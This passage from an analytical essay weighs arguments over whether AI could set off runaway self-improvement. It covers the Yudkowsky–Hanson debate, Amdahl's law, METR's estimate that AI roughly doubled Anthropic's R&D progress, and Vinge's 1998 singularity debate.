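Yudkowsky also thinks compilers can't set off runaway self-improvement. An optimising compiler turns a program into a faster one that does the same thing. If a programmer runs the compiler on its own code, the new compiler runs faster but is no better at speeding up programs.

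A compiler that makes itself faster might then have time to find a few more improvements. Suppose the first round makes it 20 percent faster and each later round adds a fifth of the previous gain. The total gain never passes 25 percent, because the compiler doesn't meet Yudkowsky's condition that each improvement set off more than one other.

Yudkowsky explained Engelbart's failure in the same way. A runaway depends on how much of a gain people can reinvest in making better tools. Suppose Engelbart expected word processing to make writers 20 percent more productive, but had overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would then be 2 percent. Most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences and good arguments, and a mouse doesn't improve the brain that does it. If each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point, Yudkowsky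 wrote, the outcome might have been different.

Engelbart's laboratory also got most of its technology from other people. Yudkowsky calculates that if a team produces 1 percent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 percent more productive speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5 percent. A group has to produce most of the technology it uses before its own improvements can set off runaway progress.

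Hanson doubted that an office worker with modern computers was only 10 percent more productive than one in the 1950s, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that his 10 percent referred only to gains that people could reinvest. Neither had measured those gains, so the Engelbart case fits both of their explanations. The tools may have contributed little to further improvements because they did not change the brain, as Yudkowsky thought, or because all tools need a large community, as Hanson thought.

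The deeper disagreement in Hanson and Yudkowsky is about which similarities matter. Yudkowsky emphasises "recursivity", roughly how quickly a competitor can use what it produces to produce more. Hanson isn't sure he understands the term. He points out that people can describe almost any new thing as either unprecedented or another example of something familiar, depending on which features they pick. Farming, for instance, also opened up new ways to grow, which then opened up others.

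Yudkowsky gave an example of how AI would differ from earlier tools. An AI asked for a chess program writes one and is otherwise unchanged. But if the AI is asked for a better method of storing and retrieving memories, and it uses such a method itself, it can install the new one and bring a better memory to the next design problem. People have improved their knowledge and tools enormously over 10,000 years, but with much the same brains. On this view, lathes, compilers and even the scientific method belong together because none of them changed the brains that did the inventing.

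The computer scientist Douglas Lenat had already tried something like this in the early 1980s with EURISKO, a program that worked by rules of thumb. It also had rules for improving its rules, and could apply these to themselves. EURISKO became champion of a war game called Traveller without having played a person before. But its changes to itself led to fewer and fewer useful changes, even with Lenat weeding out bad rules, and it eventually stalled.

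EURISKO's loop was more closed than Engelbart's and still didn't run away, which is a problem for a simple version of step 3. Yudkowsky attributes this to the program being far worse at inventing than a person. A runaway would therefore need a machine that can change its own workings and is also good enough at design to keep finding improvements. He expected such a machine either to stall or to improve explosively, because anything in between would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. That seems too strong, because in Ord's account of a loop with a minimum generation time, progress speeds up sharply and then settles into fast, steady growth.

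In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky argued that one machine could outdo a whole civilisation. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and in three days surpassed all the knowledge of the game that people had built up over many generations. He also cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. The result suggests that a thousand people thinking together are much less than a thousand times as good as one.

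These examples show that civilisation has no general advantage over a single mind, but they are weaker evidence about research. The rules of Go determine who won, so a program can play millions of games and learn from each one without help. Few research questions have a rule that determines the answer, and an experiment can take weeks.

Yudkowsky's most general reply was that precedents can mislead. If every process that feeds on its own output counts as self-improvement, the category includes both economic growth and a nuclear explosion, and nobody would use the growth of the economy to judge how fast a bomb goes off. The reply is sound, but it also means that the bomb doesn't show that AI will improve quickly, any more than lathes and compilers show that it will improve slowly.

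### Making an equal and improving without limit

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, distinguishes two abilities that are easy to confuse. Suppose people manage to build a machine exactly as intelligent as they are. That machine could presumably build another as intelligent as itself. It doesn't follow that people or machines could keep building better ones without limit. (Chalmers avoids this gap by starting with a machine that is already better than people at designing machines.)

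Hall also distinguished unlimited improvement from speed. He estimated that if chips kept improving at the same rate, a human-level program would run 1,000 times as fast ten years later on hardware of the same price. It could take a college course in ten minutes, or produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. But making a chimpanzee 1,000 times as fast wouldn't enable it to build an AI as intelligent as itself, because a chimpanzee could never do that, however long it worked.

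Hall looked for something that did seem able to improve without limit, and settled on the scientific community. Individual scientists forget things, get stuck in their ways and die, but the community has repeatedly replaced its theories, and he saw no upper bound on what it could learn. He concluded that runaway improvement was possible but would require a community of AIs, each at the level of a research scientist. He therefore expected it to come more slowly than writers such as Vinge feared.

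Hall thus agreed with Chollet that the community is what improves, but did not share his conclusion. If improvement requires a community, people could build one out of machines. That would also answer Hanson's objection, since a large enough group of AIs might supply the thousands of small insights that Engelbart's team lacked.

A thousand copies of one model may not amount to a community, though. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that copies share the same biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Epoch AI expects that further training will eventually make teams of AIs more varied. Somebody also has to work out how to divide a project among so many researchers, and that could become the main limit on progress if AI makes researchers plentiful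 very quickly.

One of Hall's reasons for expecting slow progress has not held up. He predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, because automatic programming was among the least developed parts of the field. Programming has since become one of the most common uses of AI.

### The last tenth of the work

Both sides also appeal to Amdahl's law, the formula from computer engineering behind Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. If machines make a share p of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by a factor of

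1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and new tools make 90 days of that work ten times as fast. Those 90 days shrink to 9, but the other 10 remain, so the project takes 19 days, which is about 5.3 times as fast. Even if the tools did their part instantly, the project would still take 10 days.

| Share of the work sped up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | Instant |
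|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | no limit |

People who expect continuity compare the figures within each row. With 90 percent of the work covered, going from tools that are 10 times as fast to tools that are 1,000 times as fast less than doubles the overall speed. The top row uses a guess from Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) that AI could help with about 30 percent of what holds up commercial aviation. AI can design a better wing, but companies would still have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, convince regulators, retrain pilots and replace fleets. If the guess is right, even perfect AI would speed up progress in aviation only about 1.4 times. Vinding applies the same reasoning to AI itself, arguing that a million times as many programmers would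 soon be waiting for hardware and energy.

People who expect AI to break with the past look at how the speed-up in each column of the table grows as tools cover more of the work. When tools are 1,000 times as fast, covering 90 percent of the work gives a 9.9-fold speed-up and covering all of it gives a 1,000-fold one, so almost all of the gain comes from the last tenth. They would therefore expect a long history of tools with modest effects, because every earlier tool left some of the work to people. A machine that could do everything, as in the bottom row, would be the first that didn't.

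The dispute continues over *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* calls the scenario a bet that no slow step will hold research back. Some defenders reply that its milestones already allow for slow steps, because an AI counts as a superhuman coder only if it beats the best engineers at every part of their job, including the part hardest for AI. This is a fair reading of the bottom row, but it means that the difficulty lies in reaching the milestone, and the last few tasks could take much longer to automate than the first 90 percent.

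The formula has a weakness for both sides: it assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks, when in practice they avoid the slow ones. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guessed that progress might be 50 times as fast if AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast, but at most 5 times as fast if their computers were 1,000 times as fast instead. Under Amdahl's law, a 50-fold gain would mean that thinking takes up 98 percent of the work, and a 5-fold gain would mean that computing takes up 80 percent. Both can't be true of the same fixed set of tasks, but Yudkowsky assumed that the faster thinkers would switch to smaller experiments that finished sooner. That is reasonable, but it means that the formula can't be used to check his guesses.

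The slow step may also come after the invention. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will set the pace at which it changes society. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, while clinical trials still take years. They ask whether regulators could make testing faster, for instance by doing more of it on computers. An earlier essay by two of them, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but remained tools.

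This is strong evidence about hospitals and airlines, where AI's output has to go through institutions that AI companies don't run. It is weaker evidence about the AI companies themselves, which can use their own new models without waiting for a regulator's approval or for pilots to be retrained. Research on AI could therefore speed up a great deal while most of the economy changed slowly. Kapoor and his co-authors seem to allow for this, since they plan regular tests for recursive self-improvement.

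### Aiding the inventor or replacing the inventor

AI would be a different kind of tool if it could do the part of inventing that earlier tools left to people, including choosing what to work on and judging whether the results are any good. Lathes, compilers and design software each took over some tasks, but every round of improvement still needed people, whose numbers grow slowly and who take decades to train. A machine that only helps inventors, however powerful, would still leave progress limited by the supply of trained people.

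The 2026 study *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested this difference directly. Researchers gave some of the best AI agents (AIs that carry out long tasks on their own) the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, an AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. They did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an account of the same test, attributes this mainly to poor judgement, although the agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers.

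Two papers are a small sample, but other tests support the same conclusion. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain. In December, *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reported results on 45 tasks from AI research. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7 percent of the gap between a working baseline and a perfect score. A perfect score may be unattainable on many of the tasks, so this figure doesn't measure how much of a researcher's job the model can do.

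So far, AI mostly aids inventors, even where it speeds them up, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic. Unlike a compiler, it has been taking over more kinds of work, and nobody has shown that it can't learn judgement.

Replacing the inventor would not guarantee a runaway. Naam, who made the case about Intel in 2010, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same. Even if he is right, AI that could replace inventors would differ from every earlier tool in that the number of inventors would depend on software and computing power, as in Ord's model, rather than on how many people there were to train.

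## Is AI now speeding up the making of AI?

An AI company can hand more and more of its work to AI without making progress any faster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives as one reason that a company may need more automation just to keep up its current pace. Even if AI writes most of a company's code and saves its researchers a lot of time, those measures don't show that its models are improving faster than before. If they are, the cause may be more chips and money rather than AI.

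### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The best evidence on progress itself comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

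One measure of progress is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, that number has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on how METR analyses the data. Other choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for that drop. The data may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, which would exaggerate the recent speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR settled on a rate of about twice the old one, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

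The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how well scores on these tasks reflect wider abilities. Epoch AI similarly warned that an earlier speed-up may not have extended to tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR writes that the company removed most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Even the people who saw the redacted evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.

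Anthropic's estimates are similar. In a public report in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites further estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7 from documents that Anthropic published with new models. These estimates make it less likely that METR's figure is a quirk of its method, though they are not independent checks because they come from the company METR was studying.

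The shape of the curve is less certain than the average rate. Models in Anthropic's largest family, Claude Mythos, scored well above earlier ones. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out a single jump at Mythos with no change of rate, though he notes that the released models alone could fit that pattern. A forum user, dprkay (2026), found in *dprkay's Shortform* that METR's data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the old one. In that case, part of the 1.9 is a one-off gain, and the lasting change of rate is smaller.

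### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) arrives at the same figure.

METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. More chips may still account for much of Anthropic's progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, it contributes as much as before, and AI's contribution adds to that. METR's finding also covers only training, and a company can use extra chips to run experiments or AI agents.

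Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80 percent figure. The speed-up in late 2025 is weak evidence of a feedback loop on its own, because there had been a similar speed-up before. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, began to grow 40 percent faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new training method can therefore nearly double the rate of progress without AI doing the research. METR thinks that something other than AI probably contributed to the late 2025 speed-up too.

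However, the newer speed-up comes on top of the earlier one. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so nearly all of it falls in the period Epoch AI already counts as fast.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.)

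A model's quality depends on the computing power used to train it and on how well the software uses that power. Suppose each used to supply half of the yearly progress. If computing power keeps growing as before, doubling the total requires software to improve three times as fast, because it must supply one and a half times the old total instead of half. Cotra estimates that software must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of AI's contribution is uncertain.

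Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important, so that software progress rises with the square root of labour. To make software improve 2 to 3 times as fast with the same chips, researchers have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. They also use up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more help from AI. Cotra guesses that the speed-up needed by now is about 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

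The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate, so the 10 is how much faster researchers would have to be if AI had doubled progress. The 12 is a self-report, and people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey at Anthropic for its sample size and question framing.

Controlled trials would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. METR found that early-2025 models slowed experienced open-source developers down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which newer models sped developers up. But some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the trial, because they expected AI to speed up that work, so the trial probably understated the effect. Many developers also now run AI agents on several tasks at once, so the time they spend on one task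 is no longer a good measure of how much they get done.

The share of work that AI does is easier to measure but is weaker evidence about speed. Salvaggio cites Anthropic's figure of 80 percent, which covers code merged into the company's software but not decisions about what to try. Anthropic has also published a chart of how far AI has automated different research tasks. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extrapolated it and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, which implies that people still lead it now. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers told METR of "signs of life".

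AI scores on benchmarks of research skills have risen very quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one benchmark, CORE-Bench, in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later the test was too easy to be useful. But in such a test, someone else has already chosen the question and found an answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

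### Would the loop keep itself going?

AI can speed up AI research without the acceleration being self-sustaining. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up with no additional people or chips. They tentatively calculate that this requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From the speed-ups that engineers report, they estimate that each point has made research about 9 percent more productive since the launch of coding agents.

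Each point makes the next roughly 15 percent harder to gain, while the better AI makes research only about 9 percent more productive. With a fixed number of staff and chips, the next point would take about 5.5 percent longer than the last (1.15 divided by 1.09), so progress would gradually slow. Anthropic's progress could still double in speed because the company keeps adding people and chips, in addition to getting help from AI.

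Naam's September estimate, that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, is much more pessimistic. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that keeping up the pace of progress has taken exponentially more resources, and that large gains in AI's scores bring sharply diminishing returns. Better AI may therefore be needed just to keep progress from slowing. He also thinks data from OpenAI show how weak the loop is. His chart of the loop's strength links to a model from the Elasticity Institute, the group Cunningham and colleagues belong to.

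Cunningham and colleagues put the return at 9 percent, so it would have to be only about 1.7 times higher to reach the 15 percent threshold. If that threshold applies to Naam's estimate too, his range implies that each point now makes research only 1.5 to 3 percent more productive. The weakest input is therefore probably how much AI helps researchers today, which nobody has measured well.

The November evidence suggests that Naam's figure of 1.5 to 3 percent per point is too low. As dprkay reads METR's chart, Anthropic's scores are now rising by about 29 points a year. By Naam's figure, that would make researchers 1.5 to 2.4 times as fast, well short of the 4 to 9 times that Cotra thinks necessary to double progress. So if METR is right that AI caused most of the speed-up, AI must be helping researchers more than Naam estimated. Naam also wrote that there were no signs of acceleration, which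 no longer seems true of Anthropic.

But the same evidence doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold. Suppose that AI gave researchers no help before October 2025, and that Anthropic's staff are right that they now work 12 times as fast. A 12-fold speed-up over 29 points is about 9 percent per point, the same as Cunningham and colleagues' estimate. At 15 percent per point, the staff would be working about 58 times as fast.

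This check is rough because points on Anthropic's version of the index may not equal points on Epoch AI's, and the 15 percent threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing, as do Lifland and colleagues, so it could be above 15 percent now even if the average for the year is not.

### Do chips hold the loop back?

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion often point to the limits of hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Eth and Davidson, therefore asks whether software could improve itself in a runaway loop once AI can do all of the research. The loop runs away if software doubles in efficiency more than once for each doubling of the total amount of research. (This number of doublings is not the power r in the equation for technology's growth, but both are above 1 under the same conditions.) Cunningham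 and colleagues cite Eth and Davidson's work as evidence that the feedback in software research has historically been too weak to sustain itself without AI doing some of the research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that such models treat a large enough number of weak researchers as equal to one excellent researcher. They imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore measures two kinds of returns:

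- efficiency returns = λη / β
- capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

As before, λ allows for duplicated effort and β for ideas becoming harder to find. A 1 percent improvement in technology raises the amount of research that AI does with a given amount of computing power by η percent, and lowers the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. The number σ measures how easily progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another.

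Both returns must be above 1 for the loop to sustain itself. If AI only gets more efficient at tasks it can already do, the pace of research is limited by how fast people do the rest. Progress is also limited if AI only learns new tasks, because the same chips have to handle more of them and each gets less computing power.

| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
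| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

The loop sustained itself in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. The share is near half because efficiency returns are close to the threshold and published estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of about ten. The loop never sustained itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85 percent of the fastest fifth.

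Tadepalli's model includes a limit on the chips that run AI researchers, but not on the chips for training models or testing ideas. Much of the dispute is about these. If researchers can partly make up for a shortage of experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run, faster researchers still help. If they can't, they spend their time waiting for results. Here is how much faster software would improve, with a fixed number of chips for experiments, under three simple assumptions:

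| Can thinking replace experiments? | Researchers 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly well (Cotra's assumption) | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| Only a little | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Not at all | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(The middle row uses the harmonic mean of researchers' speed and the number of chips, each starting at 1.)

METR's findings favour the top row for now. In the middle row, software could never improve more than twice as fast, but Cotra thinks it must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. So if AI has roughly doubled progress at Anthropic, experiments can't yet limit progress that tightly, unless the company has also given researchers many more chips to run them on. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next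 year. However, Anthropic redacted the details of METR's bottleneck analysis.

A shortage of computing power could also appear later. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better algorithms have historically depended on growing amounts of computing power, and that a lack of electricity or capital could slow that growth. The faster researchers work, the more likely they are to run out of chips for testing their ideas.

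### What the speed-up means for the comparison with earlier tools

If METR is right about the cause, AI has roughly doubled the rate at which its makers improve it, within about a year and while people still lead the research. A comparable effect is hard to find in the history of lathes and computers. A tool can greatly speed up invention without replacing inventors. The doubling supports the second step of the tool-making argument more directly than the historical cases do, although the evidence comes from one company and one kind of technology.

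A runaway in the mathematical sense requires more than a doubled rate of improvement. Under Ord's condition, the time to go round the loop must also shrink rapidly towards zero, and an index of benchmark scores doesn't measure that time. For example, Anthropic could get twice as much improvement from each new model while taking just as long to train it. Its scores would rise twice as fast, but that would bring the company no closer to a singularity of Ord's kind.

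## Does an unforeseeable future mean a break in history?

Step 5 of the tool-making argument is that a break in history lies ahead. Proponents derive it from step 4, that people living before such a point could not foresee what came after it. But step 4 is only about what observers know, so it does not establish what will happen in the world. A real change can also leave people able to forecast. If the rate of progress at an AI company doubled, people could measure the new rate and use it in their forecasts.

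### Four claims in one word

Someone who says that a singularity is coming may mean any of four things:

- People's forecasts will fail.
- Some quantity, such as computing speed, will jump.
- The rate at which it grows will change.
- The formula for its growth will go to infinity.

Sandberg warns that writers often conflate things that would probably, but not necessarily, happen at the same time. Altman begins his 2025 essay with "We are past the event horizon". An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and outsiders can see nothing beyond it. He then forecasts that AI capable of novel insights will arrive in 2026, and that robots that can work in the real world may follow in 2027. Even in physics, being unable to see past a boundary is different from the rules breaking down there. A reader of *FAI FAQ draft*, a draft introduction to the subject, pointed out that known physics works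 at an event horizon and fails only near the singularity itself. AISafety.info, an educational website, notes that people have used "singularity" inconsistently and that AI alignment researchers no longer use it much.

Weather forecasts can fail without any of the other three things happening. The atmosphere obeys smooth physical laws, but small errors in measuring it grow. Suppose a forecast starts with an error of 0.1 percent, which doubles every two days. The error passes 10 percent in about two weeks, when the forecast may be of little use. Measuring the air ten times as accurately would extend the forecast by less than a week. This prediction horizon is no reason to expect a break in the atmosphere's behavior two weeks from now.

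Breaks can also be easy to foresee. Water expands by about 9 percent when it freezes at 0°C, and people in cold countries insulate their pipes because they know this. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967, after its government had spent years preparing. A factory manager who orders a second production line for March knows when output will double. Even a formula that goes to infinity gives a definite value for every moment before its final date, so forecasts based on it could be right until shortly before then.

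Surprise also does not show that progress has sped up. Sandberg describes a model, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. People barely notice differences between machines far below the human level, but they notice small differences near it. Steady progress therefore looks to them like little change for a long time, followed by a sudden leap past human intelligence.

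Sometimes people can foresee a break but not its outcome. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* cites the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote in 1873 about "singular points", where tiny causes have large effects. If a boulder is balanced on a ridge, an observer can be fairly sure that it will crash down without knowing on which side. Transpolitica similarly argues that people can expect superintelligent machines to change the world profoundly without knowing how. The two claims are consistent, but the observer expects a crash because the boulder is heavy and badly balanced, not because its path is unknown. The case for a profound change likewise has to rest on what people know about the machines.

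### Vinge and his critics in 1998

Vinge had said that things were "completely unknowable" beyond the arrival of machines smarter than people. In 1998, Hanson organised a debate about this claim. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and then anyone could join a two-week discussion on a mailing list.

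Bostrom separated three claims that Vinge seemed to combine: verticality (extremely fast progress), superintelligence and unpredictability. He asked whether, if the first two came true and the third didn't, there would have been no singularity or one that Vinge had described wrongly. He considered this a question about words, but thought people should settle it to avoid misunderstanding each other.

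Bostrom also thought that unpredictability was a very strong claim, because it means people can't know more about the world after superintelligence than the little they know now. If so, nobody could try to make that world turn out well, because nobody could tell what their actions would lead to. He thought people could predict some things about it, such as that a superintelligence would probably spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. It would also have its makers' values unless they had made a serious mistake, so a forecaster could start by asking what they wanted. They may well make such a mistake, but people can study that possibility in advance, which they couldn't do if Vinge's claim were literally true.

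The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that a prediction doesn't need to be certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody knew that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people could reasonably think it very likely. Nielsen also thought that physics could rule out some futures. In 1982, physicists showed that no device, including any not yet invented, can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s.

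Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they seem unable to think abstractly. People can use language to describe almost anything, including minds unlike their own, and they have sciences devoted to minds. He thought a mind with this general ability could understand much about more capable ones, though perhaps slowly. Groups of people already manage systems too complex for any one person to grasp. Hanson therefore thought our view of the future gradually "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than ending at a wall.

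Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the mailing-list discussion, thought that even insects predict people fairly well in the few respects that matter to them. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, and is often right. This is a good reply to the claim that nothing is predictable, but it isn't very reassuring, because a butterfly can't foresee that a farmer will plough up its meadow, which may matter more to it than anything it can predict.

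Max More, a philosopher and futurist, saw no reason why human-level AI should quickly lead to anything far more intelligent, since human-level scientists had studied intelligence for a long time without making anyone much smarter. He also doubted that a superintelligence would change everything within days or weeks, because it would need money, the cooperation of people and companies, and time to build things. He expected its effects on the world to be continuous even if it appeared suddenly, and so predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". A jump in one quantity, such as the intelligence of the best machine, doesn't have to cause a jump in another, such as economic output.

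In his answer, Vinge reduced his position to two claims. He said that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He denied three times that anything would become infinite, and said that the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of the word "singularity". He described extreme speed as a plausible side effect of superintelligence.

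Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong version of the claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible. A superhuman might, for example, have a conscious self no deeper than a person's, supported by extraordinarily good intuition. People could imagine such a being because they too rely heavily on unconscious mental activity.

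The milder claim is much easier to believe, but it gives less support to step 5 because "less understandable" is a matter of degree. A medieval miller would find a modern chip harder to understand than a water mill, but no single date separates the two. Vinge did say "qualitatively", and he may have been right that superhuman minds would be stranger than any earlier invention. If so, the strangeness of those minds, rather than the failure of forecasts, would be a reason to expect a large change.

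In *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list, Hanson (1998) accepted the milder wording and argued that the real disagreement was about timing. In his view, most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might become very hard to imagine if they kept improving their technology for a billion years. Vinge thought this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI, which he expected within decades. Vinge's main argument was an analogy with evolution, in which human thought had already outpaced natural selection.

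Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up when the processors behind it do. He objected that progress had sped up greatly over the previous hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and that computers had sped up enormously in the twentieth century without much effect on economic growth. Finney replied that computers might contribute little until they passed some threshold. METR's finding that AI has recently sped up progress at Anthropic gives his reply some support, at least for AI research.

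### A horizon that moves with the observer

Kurzweil's experience shows how much a prediction horizon depends on the person making the prediction. When he finished his first book in the 1980s, he found it hard to foresee what would follow the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. By 2001, after twenty years of thinking about it, he felt able to describe many features of life afterwards, although the machines had still not arrived.

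Kurzweil denies that there is any break in the mathematical sense, but some journalists attribute one to him. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) contrasts Altman's gradual transformation with Kurzweil's version, describing the latter as involving "an unmistakable break" and making progress impossible to predict. Kurzweil rejects both parts of that description, though he contributed to the confusion by also calling the singularity a rupture in human history.

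In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that the apparent break is an illusion that moves with the observer. If something doubles every ten years, a graph of the past century gets half its height from the last ten years, so it looks nearly flat for decades and then shoots up. The graph has the same shape whether it ends in 1900, 2000 or 2100. Extending it by another ten years makes the old steep part look flatter and adds a new one at the end.

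This is a strong objection to anyone who sees a wall in an exponential curve. It doesn't work against hyperbolic growth, where the date at which the curve becomes infinite is fixed. For the workshop whose tools double faster and faster, that date is four years from the start, no matter when someone draws the graph. Kelly's mirage argument therefore doesn't settle whether growth is exponential.

Kelly also thinks that people can't perceive a transition while they are living through it. He argues that language and writing changed human life completely, but the people who acquired them experienced only continuous, ordinary change. If Kelly is right, a break may be visible only in hindsight, which is nearly the opposite of step 4, where people see a wall ahead of them.

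The philosopher Karl Popper had a more general argument that people can't foresee the future. Mises Wire sets it out in three steps:

1. The growth of knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

*Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper's reason for the second step: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, someone in 1957 who understood exactly how the internet would work would already have made much of the discovery.

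If Popper is right, step 4 of the tool-making argument is true, but it has been true in every age. For example, nobody in 1400 could have described what people would know in 1900. If unforeseeable knowledge meant a break in history, every year would count as a singularity. And if forecasts of new knowledge fail whether or not a break is coming, their failure is not evidence for or against one.

Popper's argument has a limit that matters here. It rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance, but not estimating how much progress there will be. Chip makers have planned how many transistors they would put on a chip years before their engineers knew how to do it. In the same way, people might be unable to say what a superhuman machine would invent but still be able to estimate how fast some measure of technology would rise. (They might be wrong, of course, but not because of Popper's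 argument.)

### When a shorter horizon is evidence

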